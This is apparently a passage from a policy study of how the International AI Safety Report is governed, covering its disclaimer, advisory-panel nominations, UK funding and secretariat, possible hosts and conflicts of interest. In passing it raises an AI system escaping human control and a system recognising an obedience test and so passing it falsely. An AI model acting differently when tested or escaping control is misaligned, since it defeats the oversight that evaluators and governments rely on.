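The proposal's weakness is that a vote does not make a scientific statement more accurate. A large majority might amend a sentence for political reasons, as delegates did in Berlin. For a certificate, it would be safer to let the council reject or send back a finding but not rewrite it. Governments could then refuse to rely on the scientists' conclusion, but they could not publish a different one under the scientists' names.

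### Who would stand behind a certificate

According to the disclaimer in the interim version, the January 2025 edition and the first key update, the report "does not represent" the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition changed this to "does not necessarily represent". Taken literally, the older wording meant that the chair did not hold the views in a text over which he had the final say, while the newer wording leaves open whether he does.

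The disclaimer is reasonable for an assessment. Nobody could be expected to agree with every sentence of a long report by many people, and a specialist in employment should not have to answer for the section on biological weapons. The disclaimer also lets governments support the work without accepting each finding, which probably makes it easier for rival states to take part.

Somebody has to answer for a certificate. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress could question the Federal Aviation Administration about its approval of the aircraft. If the report had certified superintelligence and the system then escaped human control, there would be no obvious body to question. The governments and the writers could both point to the disclaimer. The panel could add that it had given only technical feedback and that, as the 2026 edition also states, it endorses no "particular policy or regulatory approach",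 which lifting a ban would be hard to describe as anything but.

The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report under both the rules and the disclaimer. But the rules do not make the chair answerable to anyone in particular, and they provide for no inquiry or appeal. Nor could one scientist compensate the people harmed by a mistake on this scale. A legislature that had tied its ban to the report would bear some of the blame for relying on it, even though it had not judged the evidence itself.

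Governments could drop the disclaimer for this one finding and have the chair, the writers and the panel members each record whether they agree with it and why. Readers could then see how broad the agreement was and who had vouched for the finding. But panel members who work for their governments would probably ask their ministries what to write, which would expose the finding to some of the bargaining that giving the chair the final say avoids.

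## How governments nominate the advisory panel

Each country that the UK invited to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit can name one person to the panel, as can the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report's rules place almost no limits on whom governments choose, and that choice affects how many members would need to consult a ministry before endorsing a finding. In July 2025, most panel members were officials.

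### How a person gets a seat

Under the UK government's 2024 rules, people can join the panel only if a country nominates them. The secretariat leads the work of forming the panel with the governments concerned, but the rules don't give it or the chair the power to reject a nominee. The panel is therefore the only formal group of advisers that the chair does not choose.

The rules do not require nominees to have expertise or be independent. A nominee does not need to have done research on AI, and a government can choose a minister's aide or a company executive. The rules also set no term of office, and governments have changed their nominees between editions.

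The rules call for a review of the membership after each AI Safety Summit but do not specify who should conduct it or what would count against a member. Summits have since taken place in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, but the UK government has recorded only one update to the list of members, five months after the Paris summit.

The first panel had 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The OECD had joined by January 2025, although the rules don't describe how to add a seat. No country left out of the original invitation has joined since.

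Members comment on drafts at two or more meetings, and after publication the UK government expects them to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This is useful for an assessment, since a civil servant can put a long report in front of a busy minister. It would be awkward for a safety certificate, because the people who were supposed to look for faults in a finding would also have agreed to publicise it.

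### The members in July 2025

The UK government's list of 4 July 2025 has 33 seats, two of them vacant, and gives a job for each of the 31 members. The count below groups members by those jobs. Officials are people who work for a government, a public authority or an intergovernmental organisation, or whose listed job is to advise a government. People at universities and research institutes count as academics or research leaders, even if the state funds the institute. People at companies count as industry.

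| Type of member | Number | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 19 | Canada, EU, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, OECD, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, UK, UN, US |
| Academics or research leaders | 9 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Rwanda, Spain, Ukraine |
| Industry | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Unclear | 1 | Republic of Korea |
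| Vacant | 2 | Australia, Philippines |

The Korean member's job is unclear because his entry repeats the Nigerian member's job title word for word, evidently by mistake. Three other members could be counted as either researchers or officials. The Dutch member is a research fellow at a council that advises the government, the Rwandan member runs a technology policy centre, and the Ukrainian member chairs an expert committee on AI. The panel has 18 officials without these three and 21 with them, a majority of its 31 members either way.

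Governments had different ideas of what the job involves. The United States chose Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. China chose Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. All three had the same standing on the panel.

The panel's stated task is to give technical feedback. The Canadian, British and New Zealand members were all official science advisers, but some of the officials' titles point to foreign relations or project management. Members with those titles could probably tell the writers whether a minister would understand a chapter, but they might be less help in judging whether an experiment supports the writers' conclusion. Job titles are a poor guide to what someone knows, however, and a lawyer may have worked on AI for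 years.

The line between officials and academics is less firm than the table suggests. In the interim version of May 2024, Privitera and colleagues list the Italian member, Andrea Monti, under the University of Chieti-Pescara. Eight months later, he was still on the panel, but the UK government listed him as a legal expert for an undersecretary in the Italian prime minister's office. He would have been counted as an academic in the first list and an official in the second.

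### The members for the 2026 edition

The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, names 32 panel members among its authors. Of these, 28 were already on the July list and four were new. Guillaume Avrin of France, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland and Warren were no longer listed.

One of these was Liming Zhu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, who took the vacant Australian seat. The others were Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght. The author list does not give their countries, but by elimination they must hold the French, Irish and Philippine seats. Nobody replaced Warren.

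If the 28 continuing members still had the jobs listed in July, the panel for the second edition included 16 officials, ten academics or research leaders and two people from industry. The remaining members were the Korean member and the three newcomers whose jobs the author list does not give. Officials would therefore have made up at least half of the panel, counted by the same rule as before.

### Representatives and independent experts

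A government's representative presents that government's position, and the government can instruct or replace them. An expert serving in a personal capacity gives their own judgement, and whoever appointed them has no right to dictate it. The same professor could serve in either role, so readers need to know which one the professor has accepted.

According to the European Commission, experts on the EU's own scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. They sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes their biographies and declarations of interest. Most of them work in academia. These arrangements can't guarantee independent judgement, and an expert who hopes for a second term may still be careful about offending the Commission. But an expert under pressure could at least point to the terms of the appointment.

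The International AI Safety Report's documents contain no such statement about its advisory panel, and they use several descriptions that do not fit together.

- In the 2024 rules, the UK government calls the members "nominated representatives" of the nations at Bletchley Park.
- On the web page that carries those rules, the UK government writes of "nominees" from countries but "representatives" of the EU, the OECD and the UN. This might be a deliberate distinction, except that the list of members on the same site calls all of them representatives.
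- In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues use both words. Their executive summary also counts the nominees among the "over 100 independent experts" who guided the work.

By that last description, Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European AI Office, and Amandeep Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, are both independent experts. They may well give frank technical advice, but each was nominated by his employer and is not independent of it.

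The announcements of new members were no clearer. Nuria Oliver directs ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain. Her colleague de Miguel (2024) wrote in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* that she would provide "expert feedback" and, in the next sentence, that she was "Spain's representative". The Australian government also calls Zhu "Australia's representative".

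Outsiders cannot tell whether a panel member speaks for a government. "Representative" may just be a loose word for the person from a particular country, and a university professor on the panel may never receive an instruction. When Seoighe complained in 2024 that the interim version was too negative, he could have been giving his own opinion or the Irish government's position, and a reader deciding how much weight to give the objection would have wanted to know which.

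### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States was on the panel from the start. Its first nominee was Saif M. Khan, a senior adviser on critical and emerging technologies at the Commerce Department, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*. The UK government credits him as a contributor to the January 2025 edition. Warren held the seat by July 2025, after a change of administration in Washington.

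The public record does not show exactly when the United States left. The UK government gave the number of countries on the panel as 30 in the first key update, in October 2025, and again in the second, that November. That figure does not prove that the United States was still active, because the July list had also counted countries with vacant seats. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, listed 29 nominating countries, and the United States was the one missing.

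Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He expressed mild regret, saying that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

No reason for the decision seems to be public. The Commerce Department did not reply to a journalist who asked about it. American officials may have disliked something in the text, or the decision may have had little to do with AI research, since the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

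The broader explanation is slightly better supported. A nominee who objected to a particular passage could have asked for a note of dissent, which would have recorded the objection and kept the American seat. But a government might prefer to leave quietly rather than publish a scientific argument that other experts could criticize, so the absence of a stated objection is very weak evidence for it.

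It is also unclear what there was to sign, since the 2024 rules do not mention signatures. The United States most likely refused to let its name appear on the edition. Bengio says the country declined, not Warren, which suggests that in practice the seat belonged to the government. If panel members served in a personal capacity, a nominee could have stayed on after her government lost interest.

The published edition may still reflect American comments made before the withdrawal. The writers do not attribute suggestions in the text, so some of the wording could come from a government that is not listed as a contributor.

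The International AI Safety Report still drew on American expertise, with writers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and industry reviewers from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The practical loss was therefore modest for an assessment. It would be much greater for a finding meant to end a ban on superintelligence, because the US government, which has authority over several of the leading developers, could truthfully say that it had never agreed to the finding.

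### What it means for governments to back the report

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), published by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the edition as "backed by" an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The edition itself describes a more limited role, in which the panel "provided technical feedback only".

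Both statements can be true if "backed by" means that governments support the project and contribute people to it. But many readers would take it to mean that the governments agree with the findings, which the edition's disclaimer rules out. A government can also use whichever meaning suits it, mentioning its backing at a summit and then pointing to the disclaimer when a company complains about a chapter on risk.

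The phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" is also accurate, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries. Earlier publications gave the number of countries as 30, and the newer wording makes it hard to notice that there is now one fewer.

This looseness dates from the panel's creation. When the UK government announced the first members in 2024, Bengio predicted that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in" writing the report. But under the rules published the same day, their nominees could only comment on drafts.

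The American refusal suggests that governments attach some political meaning to being on the list. If a place on the panel meant only giving technical comments, a government that had already given them would have had little to gain by removing its name. A certificate would have to be more precise, with each government stating whether it had checked the finding, accepted it, or merely paid someone to read a draft.

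### Whether governments should choose

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary in 2024, argued that the panel would bring a diverse range of opinions to the report. Government nomination helps with that. If the chair picked all his advisers by publication record, most would probably come from China and a few rich countries. Each country has one seat, so Rwanda and Chile have the same place in the meetings as Germany and Japan.

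Government nomination also gives the chair critics he did not pick. A chair who wanted to avoid disagreement could choose writers and senior advisers who shared his views, but he could not choose the panel's members. For anyone worried about how much power the rules give the chair, this may be the best reason to keep some form of government nomination.

Another reason to let governments nominate panel members is the hope that they will then take the report more seriously. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives "political buy-in" as its reason for letting an advisory council amend a UN panel's report. China in particular might pay little attention to a review run from London if it had no say over who took part. But the American withdrawal shows how fragile such government support is.

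The main argument against nomination is that a nominee may depend on the government that sent them. If an official calls a draft too alarming, the writers have to guess whether the official doubts the evidence or is protecting a national industry, and the official may not be free to explain. Academics are less exposed to this pressure, although a professor at a state institution may also consider what the government would like to hear.

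This dependence does limited damage now because the writers can ignore a bad comment. It would matter more if people treated the panel's agreement as proof of a scientific consensus. If all 32 members endorsed a finding that developers can build superintelligence safely, and the 16 officials among them voted as their employers instructed, the result would look like 32 expert opinions. But at most 16 members would have given their own opinion, and the rest would have shown only that their governments or organisations were content with the finding.

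Governments also do not always fill their seats. Australia and the Philippines had no member in July 2025, when work on the second edition was well under way. An empty seat does little harm to an advisory panel, but a body with a voting threshold would need a rule on whether vacant seats count towards it. Without one, a government could affect the outcome just by not nominating anyone.

### Countries without a seat

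For the second edition, 29 of the UN's 193 member states had a nominee on the panel. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among them. The countries without a nominee included South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Russia, as well as Pakistan and Bangladesh, which each have more than 150 million people. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain each had their own nominee and also shared the EU's nominee, while the other 21 EU countries had only the EU's.

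This pattern goes back to the guest list for a two-day summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Britain could reasonably invite whomever it liked, and a smaller group is easier to convene. But the invitations were not meant to decide which countries should have a say in whether anyone may build superintelligence. A system that escaped human control would also endanger people in the 164 other countries, and Russia could hardly be expected to respect a certificate just because its rivals' nominees had approved it.

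The UN's seat only partly makes up for the countries that lack a nominee, because Gill works for the UN Secretary-General and does not represent them. The newer UN panel has a broader membership. The General Assembly appointed its members, who come from all five of the UN's regions, according to the United Nations. But adding 164 seats to the report's panel would make its meetings unmanageable, and it would not make the panel more independent if most of the new members were officials.

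Another option is to split the diplomatic and scientific roles between two groups. The Oxford initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends an advisory council of 40 member states and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, supported by working groups. For superintelligence, the experts could judge whether scientists broadly agree, and the council could decide whether governments accept the result. A country that disliked the result could vote against it in the council, as the United States might have done in 2026, without removing an expert from the committee.

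## The UK secretariat, ownership and funding

The UK has only one seat on the advisory panel, but its role in the rest of the project is unique among governments. It commissioned the report, pays under every contract made public so far, employs most of the secretariat and owns the copyright.

Each of these ties gives a government a different kind of influence. A government that commissions a report can set its subject and choose its leader, and one that funds it can stop paying. A government that supplies the staff has its own employees present while the writers settle the text, and one that owns the report may control how and when it is published. A government can have one of these ties without the others. For example, it could pay for a report that a university staffs and owns.

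### Commissioning and ownership

The UK government's press release for the January 2025 edition described the report as "mandated by more than 30 countries", including China and the United States. Those countries did support the project, but a British minister chose its chair, Yoshua Bengio. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, announced a contract for the second edition in *International Resource* (2025). The notice describes Bengio's role as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" and says the Secretary of State had agreed to extend his term by 12 months. It mentions no approval from the other countries, though they may have been content with this.

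Accounts of who wrote the report's rules differ. The UK government says the chair and the advisory panel agreed on them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford and elsewhere, says the UK "unilaterally established" them. Both could be true if British officials drafted the rules and the panel accepted them. The government published the rules on the day it announced the panel's first members, so any negotiation took place before any panel members had been publicly named.

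The British state owns the report's copyright. The 2024 rules provided for this only for the interim version and the first full edition, but the second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, is also marked "Crown owned 2026". The January 2025 edition has a number in DSIT's research series.

Ownership matters little once an edition is out, because the UK releases the text under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source. If a later British government took an edition offline, other governments could lawfully republish it.

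Ownership could matter a great deal before publication. The rules give the chair the final say over the text, but they do not specify who decides whether and when to publish it. The UK put the first full edition on its own website and later moved it to a separate site for the series. If a ban on superintelligence depended on the report, a government could keep the ban in force by withholding an edition, without changing the findings.

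British ministers also write forewords to the report. In the January 2025 edition, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and the French minister Clara Chappaz called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". In the second edition, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to "security, opportunity and growth" and restated his government's commitment to the UK AI Security Institute. The rules require reports to be neutral on policy, and a foreword about growth would be inappropriate in front of a finding that allowed companies to build superintelligence, even though readers can easily tell a signed foreword from the scientists' text and ministers often introduce reports that their departments pay for.

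### What the secretariat does

The secretariat for the January 2025 edition had eight people at the UK institute and two at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. For the second edition, the UK institute had nine and Mila had five, so Mila's share rose from a fifth to more than a third. Both of the original Mila staff worked on the second edition, but only three of the UK institute's original eight did.

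The UK government assigned the secretariat the tasks below in the 2024 rules. The second column gives one way each task could affect the text.

| Task | Possible effect on the text |
|---|---|
| Handle the recruitment of writers and advise the chair on whom to choose | Different writers will select and weigh studies differently |
| Form the advisory panel with governments, and convene it | The timetable determines how long members have to study a draft |
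| Collate the panel's comments | A summary can make a serious objection look minor |
| Coordinate the edits that follow | Staff may suggest wording or decide which edits to deal with first |
| Advise on making the report suitable for a policy audience | Simpler wording can lose a qualification |
| Work with the chair to bring panel members to agreement | Vague wording can hide a disagreement |
| Advise the chair in all other duties | The rules set no limits on this advice |
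| Explore options for future reports | A future edition may depend on the options staff put forward |

Collating comments and advising on presentation probably matter most. A panel member might write that a test of an AI system's obedience proves nothing, because the system could have recognised the test. If an official shortened this to a request for "more detail on testing", the writers could add detail without fixing the flaw. Advice on presentation would have most effect on the executive summary, which ministers are more likely to read than the chapters.

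No evidence has emerged that the secretariat has distorted a comment. The rules offer some protection, because the chair runs the panel's meetings and hears objections directly, and members see a near-final version. Outsiders cannot check, though. The rules call for an open process but make an exception for "government confidentiality and security classification issues", and they do not require anyone to publish the comments or the secretariat's advice. Publishing each comment with the writers' reply would be an easy remedy, and a body that certified safety would almost certainly need to do this.

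The institute's staff do not formally write the report, and none of the writers named in the second edition lists the institute as an employer. Its scientists can contribute informally. In the January 2025 edition, the secretariat thanked Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, among others for "support, comments and feedback". Chris Johnson, the UK's member of the advisory panel that reviewed that edition, was DSIT's chief scientific adviser. DSIT also paid for the report and employed most of the secretariat.

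### The claim of no government influence

The UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the January 2025 edition. On the same web page, it praised the "valuable input" of industry leaders and said that the chair and writers had included feedback where needed. The first statement cannot be literally true if the writers accepted even one correction from a company or a government's nominee.

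The government most likely meant that neither companies nor governments could dictate the text. This narrower claim is believable. It is consistent with the chair having the final say and with the second edition's statement that the writing team "jointly had full discretion". No writer is known to have complained of British interference. If the UK had demanded a change, more than 30 writers and a large group of senior advisers could have noticed, and many of them work at foreign universities that do not depend on DSIT.

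But a government can influence a text without making demands. Officials can help choose writers who already share their view of the subject, or persuade a chair to leave a topic for the next edition. Either would change the report, even if the writers kept full discretion over what they wrote. The assurances of independence also come from the government that commissioned the report and from people working on it. An independent auditor with access to the drafts and comments could give better evidence, but the rules do not provide for one.

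### The money

In November 2026, Kahl's commentary *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) drew attention to a £720,000 British contract with Mila. Official records confirm the sum. DSIT announced on 23 April 2025 that it intended to award the contract without competition. According to the later award notice, DSIT made the decision on 19 May and expected the work to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026.

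The contract made Mila responsible for finding, employing and paying the technical specialists who write the report, as well as designers, proofreaders and copyeditors. DSIT said it did not invite other bids mainly because Mila had the necessary expertise in AI safety and because it was "essential" that the writers be accountable to Bengio as chair, which a contract with his own institute would ensure.

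This arrangement helps independence in one way, because British officials do not directly employ the writers. But it also makes the writers more dependent on the chair, because an organisation he founded handles their contracts and pay. DSIT's reasoning is more consistent with the rules than with the editions' description of experts jointly controlling the content. Kahl reports that DSIT prepared the conflicts of interest assessment that the law requires for the contract, and that a minister did not agree to publish it when asked in the House of Lords.

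Two smaller contracts are also public. The UK government awarded Mila £200,000 on 16 August 2024, again without competition, on the grounds that only Mila could do the work. The contract covered the first full edition and the interim version, although the interim version had come out three months earlier. DSIT hired Acolad UK, a translation company, for £62,820 to translate the second edition (DSIT, 2025).

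The three contracts total £982,820. The full cost to the UK must be higher, because this total excludes the salaries of the institute's secretariat staff. Governments presumably pay their own officials on the advisory panel, and universities may have contributed the writers' time, but nobody seems to have published figures for either. No other government, company or foundation is known to have paid towards the report's production. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the report "UK-funded". Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies.

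The report is publicly funded, so it does not rely on company fees as the Food and Drug Administration does. An AI developer that disliked a chapter could not threaten to withdraw funding, but the UK could, and there is no second funder to make up the loss.

The sums are small enough for other governments to share. If the 29 countries that nominated panel members for the second edition had split the £720,000 contract equally, each would have paid about £25,000. The contract was worth about 1% of the £66 million that the UK AI Security Institute says it receives each year. Money is therefore probably not the main obstacle to making the report less dependent on the UK.

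The contract's short length is a more serious weakness. It was due to end on 31 March 2026, less than two months after the second edition came out. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended the same day, and Kahl found no renewal. Governments can tolerate gaps between editions of an assessment, but a certifier could not keep monitoring what it had approved if its staff had to wait for a minister to sign the next contract. A minister could also avoid an unwelcome finding by letting the contract lapse, without having to argue with the scientists.

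### The institute's other work

The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of DSIT with more than 100 technical staff, runs the secretariat as a minor part of its work. It tests advanced AI models before and after their release. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute also researches ways to keep AI systems under control and funds outside research on this, including a project that Bengio leads.

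The AI Security Institute treats the report as part of its own output. In May 2024 it listed the interim version as "Product 3" in an account of its work that also covered Inspect, its software for testing models. It also presents the report's launch as a step towards "shaping global AI governance". A host that is proud of a report will probably look after it well, but may also be reluctant to hand it over or to accept criticism of its own methods in it.

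#### Dependence on developers

The institute's testing depends on the companies that make the models. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, which it could not have done without access to the models.

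This access proved uncertain in autumn 2026. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The same month, the institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

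A certifier in the same institute would share this dependence. If it refused to approve a company's plans for superintelligence, the company could stop giving the institute early access to its models. The institute's testers would therefore have a reason to want a more lenient decision, even if nobody asked the certifier for one. The US government would have similar leverage, because most of the companies are American.

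#### Dependence on the British government

The institute also serves a government that wants economic growth from AI. When the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, Baroness Lloyd opened the government's reply by citing advanced AI's "transformative potential for the UK", including for economic growth, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In June a minister told Parliament that the UK was working with other countries to "seize the opportunities" of AI and was well placed to lead through the institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In another debate published by Westminster Brief, a member of the Lords described a recommendation to strengthen the institute "in a way that does not impede growth".

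None of this would necessarily make the institute too lenient. Its budget and reputation depend on people taking the dangers of AI seriously, so it could also have a reason to keep finding superintelligence unsafe for longer than the evidence warranted. Nobody can say in advance which pressure would be stronger, and people who disagreed with a finding in either direction could argue that the institute's interests had influenced it.

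Foreign governments may care more about the institute's place in the British state than about growth. The institute advertises its backing from the prime minister's office, and its former interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In September 2026, the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI. These people may be very well qualified to test models, but China or Russia would have obvious grounds to distrust a certificate prepared in their organisation.

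#### Judging the host's own evidence

The report's writers review published research, and the AI Security Institute publishes many of its evaluations. In one recent study, the institute found that recent downloadable models had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The writers could reasonably use that result in a chapter on AI and cyberattacks, and they could hardly make a finding on superintelligence without considering the institute's work on whether people can control advanced systems.

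This overlap mostly helps an assessment. The secretariat works close to people who understand the latest models, and the writers can compare the institute's results with those of other laboratories. But if the report were used to certify a system, the certifier would partly be judging its own host's evidence. A writer who thought the institute had tested a system badly would have to make that case through a secretariat run largely by the testers' colleagues. The testers would also learn early which of their results the decision depended on.

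A certifier that stayed at the institute could reduce the problem by having an outside laboratory repeat the most important tests and having people who don't work for the institute handle objections. It would still depend on developers and the British government, which is why the secretariat's location matters.

### The search for a long-term home

In January 2025, the UK announced that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home" for the report. The announcement included no deadline and did not specify who would choose the home.

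Pouget and colleagues had considered possible hosts five months earlier, after a workshop in July 2024, and rated three candidates. They wanted a host that had the necessary expertise and resources, that no government or company could capture, and that could withstand political and commercial disputes. It also had to attract a broad range of countries, including at least those most involved in advanced AI.

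| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network was a planned group of government institutes similar to the UK's. It would have kept the report close to people who test advanced models and spread the work among several countries. But only ten countries and the EU had committed to it, fewer than had backed the report at Bletchley Park, and China was not among them. The authors rated its independence as mixed because government institutes remain subject to domestic politics, which is equally true of the present host.

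The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, already publishes technical reports every year. Pouget and colleagues considered it arguably a more reliable choice than the network, but doubted that China could take part as an equal. OECD members also generally decide by consensus, so a dispute between them could delay the work.

The International Science Council brings together scientific organisations from many countries and does not belong to any government, which makes it attractive for a finding that rival states would have to accept. But its funding often comes project by project, which could leave a report nearly as insecure as a ten-month contract does. The authors also doubted that the Council could deal with AI companies as firmly as a body with closer ties to governments could.

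They advised against giving this report to the UN. They thought a UN secretariat would struggle to match the knowledge of the British institute, which they called "a significant boon" to the report. But they considered a UN-led report the most viable option if the world could have only one. One of the two lead authors, Claire Dennis, shares a name with a member of the secretariat for the January 2025 edition, so the praise may come partly from an insider.

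Pouget and colleagues were rating possible hosts for an assessment, and they offered their ratings as first impressions to guide further analysis. A certifier would need independence and robustness more than speed. They rated the International Science Council highest on independence and the network highest on robustness, but rated no candidate strong on both.

The network's rating for robustness also looks too high now. In 2024 the authors thought dramatic disagreements among its members were unlikely, because it was small and focused on technical work. The reported American request to keep new models from British testers put two of its leading members in conflict over that work. Moving the report to the network also wouldn't clearly separate it from the UK. In July 2025, the members elected Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, as the network's chair, according to THE AI's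 *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair of International*. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The authors also recommended keeping the British arrangement until another was ready, and governments have in effect done so. Nearly two years after the UK's announcement, no government or organisation seems to have publicly agreed to take over the secretariat. The institute was still part of DSIT at the end of November 2026, when its directors published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Finlay has called for closer links between the report, the UN panel and similar efforts, but these would not require a new host.

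The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be a natural time to settle the matter. The Swiss government wants the summit to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. But publishing a new edition in time for the summit may require an earlier decision. The contract to pay writers for the second edition began about eight months before publication. On the same schedule, an edition for Geneva would have needed a contract by about October 2026, and none seems to be public. The paperwork may just be late, as it was in 2024.

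## Conflicts of interest and prior positions

Moving the secretariat would free a finding on superintelligence from the interests of the secretariat's British host, but not from those of the people who write and approve the finding. A conflict of interest is a financial tie or another role that could sway a person's judgement, or reasonably appear to, such as owning shares in an AI developer while judging whether its system is safe. A prior position is a public stand a person has already taken on the question to be judged. For example, a scientist may have long argued that such systems are dangerous, even with no money at stake.

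Some people have both a conflict of interest and a prior position. For example, someone who thinks AI is dangerous may start an organisation to make it safer, and the organisation will then need donors who share that worry.

### Why rules treat them differently

Most rules are strict about conflicts of interest and fairly tolerant of prior positions. Officials can check a contract or a shareholding, and its holder can usually resign or sell, but nobody can give up an opinion on request. An opinion may also come from studying the evidence, whereas owning shares in a company does not help anyone judge whether its product is safe.

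American courts make a similar distinction. Federal judges must step aside over even a small financial stake in one of the parties, but may hear a case on a legal question they have written about. In 1972 William Rehnquist, then a new Supreme Court justice, refused to step aside from a case about army surveillance of civilians. He argued that a justice with no views at all on constitutional law would be unqualified rather than unbiased. His critics reasonably objected that he had discussed that very lawsuit in testimony to Congress before joining the court.

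A federal appeals court had enforced such a limit two years earlier. It ruled that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission should not have taken part in a case against a finishing school. General views were acceptable, but he had given a speech that seemed to prejudge that particular case.

### Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

The mildest remedy is disclosure: publishing an expert's ties and letting readers decide how much they matter. This keeps the expert's knowledge available and takes little effort. Disclosure helps much less with a certificate than with an assessment, because readers who cannot judge the evidence also cannot tell how far to discount the verdict.

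Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. It works well when the conflict affects a small part of a person's duties, such as one application out of fifty, but badly when a body has only one decision to make, or when the recused person has already chosen the other members and set the question.

Exclusion keeps the person off the body altogether. This reassures outsiders the most, but it can remove people who are hard to replace in a small field.

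In September 2026, the chair of the UK House of Commons science committee wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, who planned to take a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. The committee chair called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment officials had carried out before agreeing to it, and when a conflict becomes too serious for recusal to solve. Much of ARIA's work involves AI, so if Clifford recused himself from everything that might affect Anthropic, he could have little left to do as chair.

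### What the report discloses

Paragraph 7 of the 2024 rules, which the UK government published, requires reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". A later paragraph limits the rules that follow it to the first two publications, so paragraph 7 seems to apply to every edition.

The rules don't explain how to meet this requirement. They don't define what counts as an interest, require contributors to declare their interests, or assign anyone to check the declarations. They also have no procedure for recusal or exclusion. The only specific duty is to publish contributors' names.

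In the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues give an affiliation for each writer and senior adviser. The front matter contains no declarations of interest, and there seems to be no separate public register, though the project may collect declarations privately. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*, the government said in May 2024 that everyone joining the research unit of the institute that hosts the secretariat had to declare conflicts. It is unclear whether a similar rule covers the report's writers, most of whom work elsewhere.

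A list of writers' affiliations reveals less about conflicts of interest than a declaration of interests would. The writer Anson Ho works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that developed a difficult mathematics test, FrontierMath, with money from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the funding only after it had published the test, and later accepted that it should have been more open. The report lists another writer, Girish Sastry, as "Independent", although he used to work at OpenAI. Neither fact suggests that their contributions were biased, but the list does not show either connection to OpenAI.

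Affiliations also go out of date. One writer, Nicole Wheeler, works at ARIA, and nobody reading the edition in February 2026 could have known about its chair's plans that September. This hardly matters for a finished assessment, but a certifier that monitored a system after approving it would need its members to update their declarations for as long as the monitoring continued.

### The part played by AI companies

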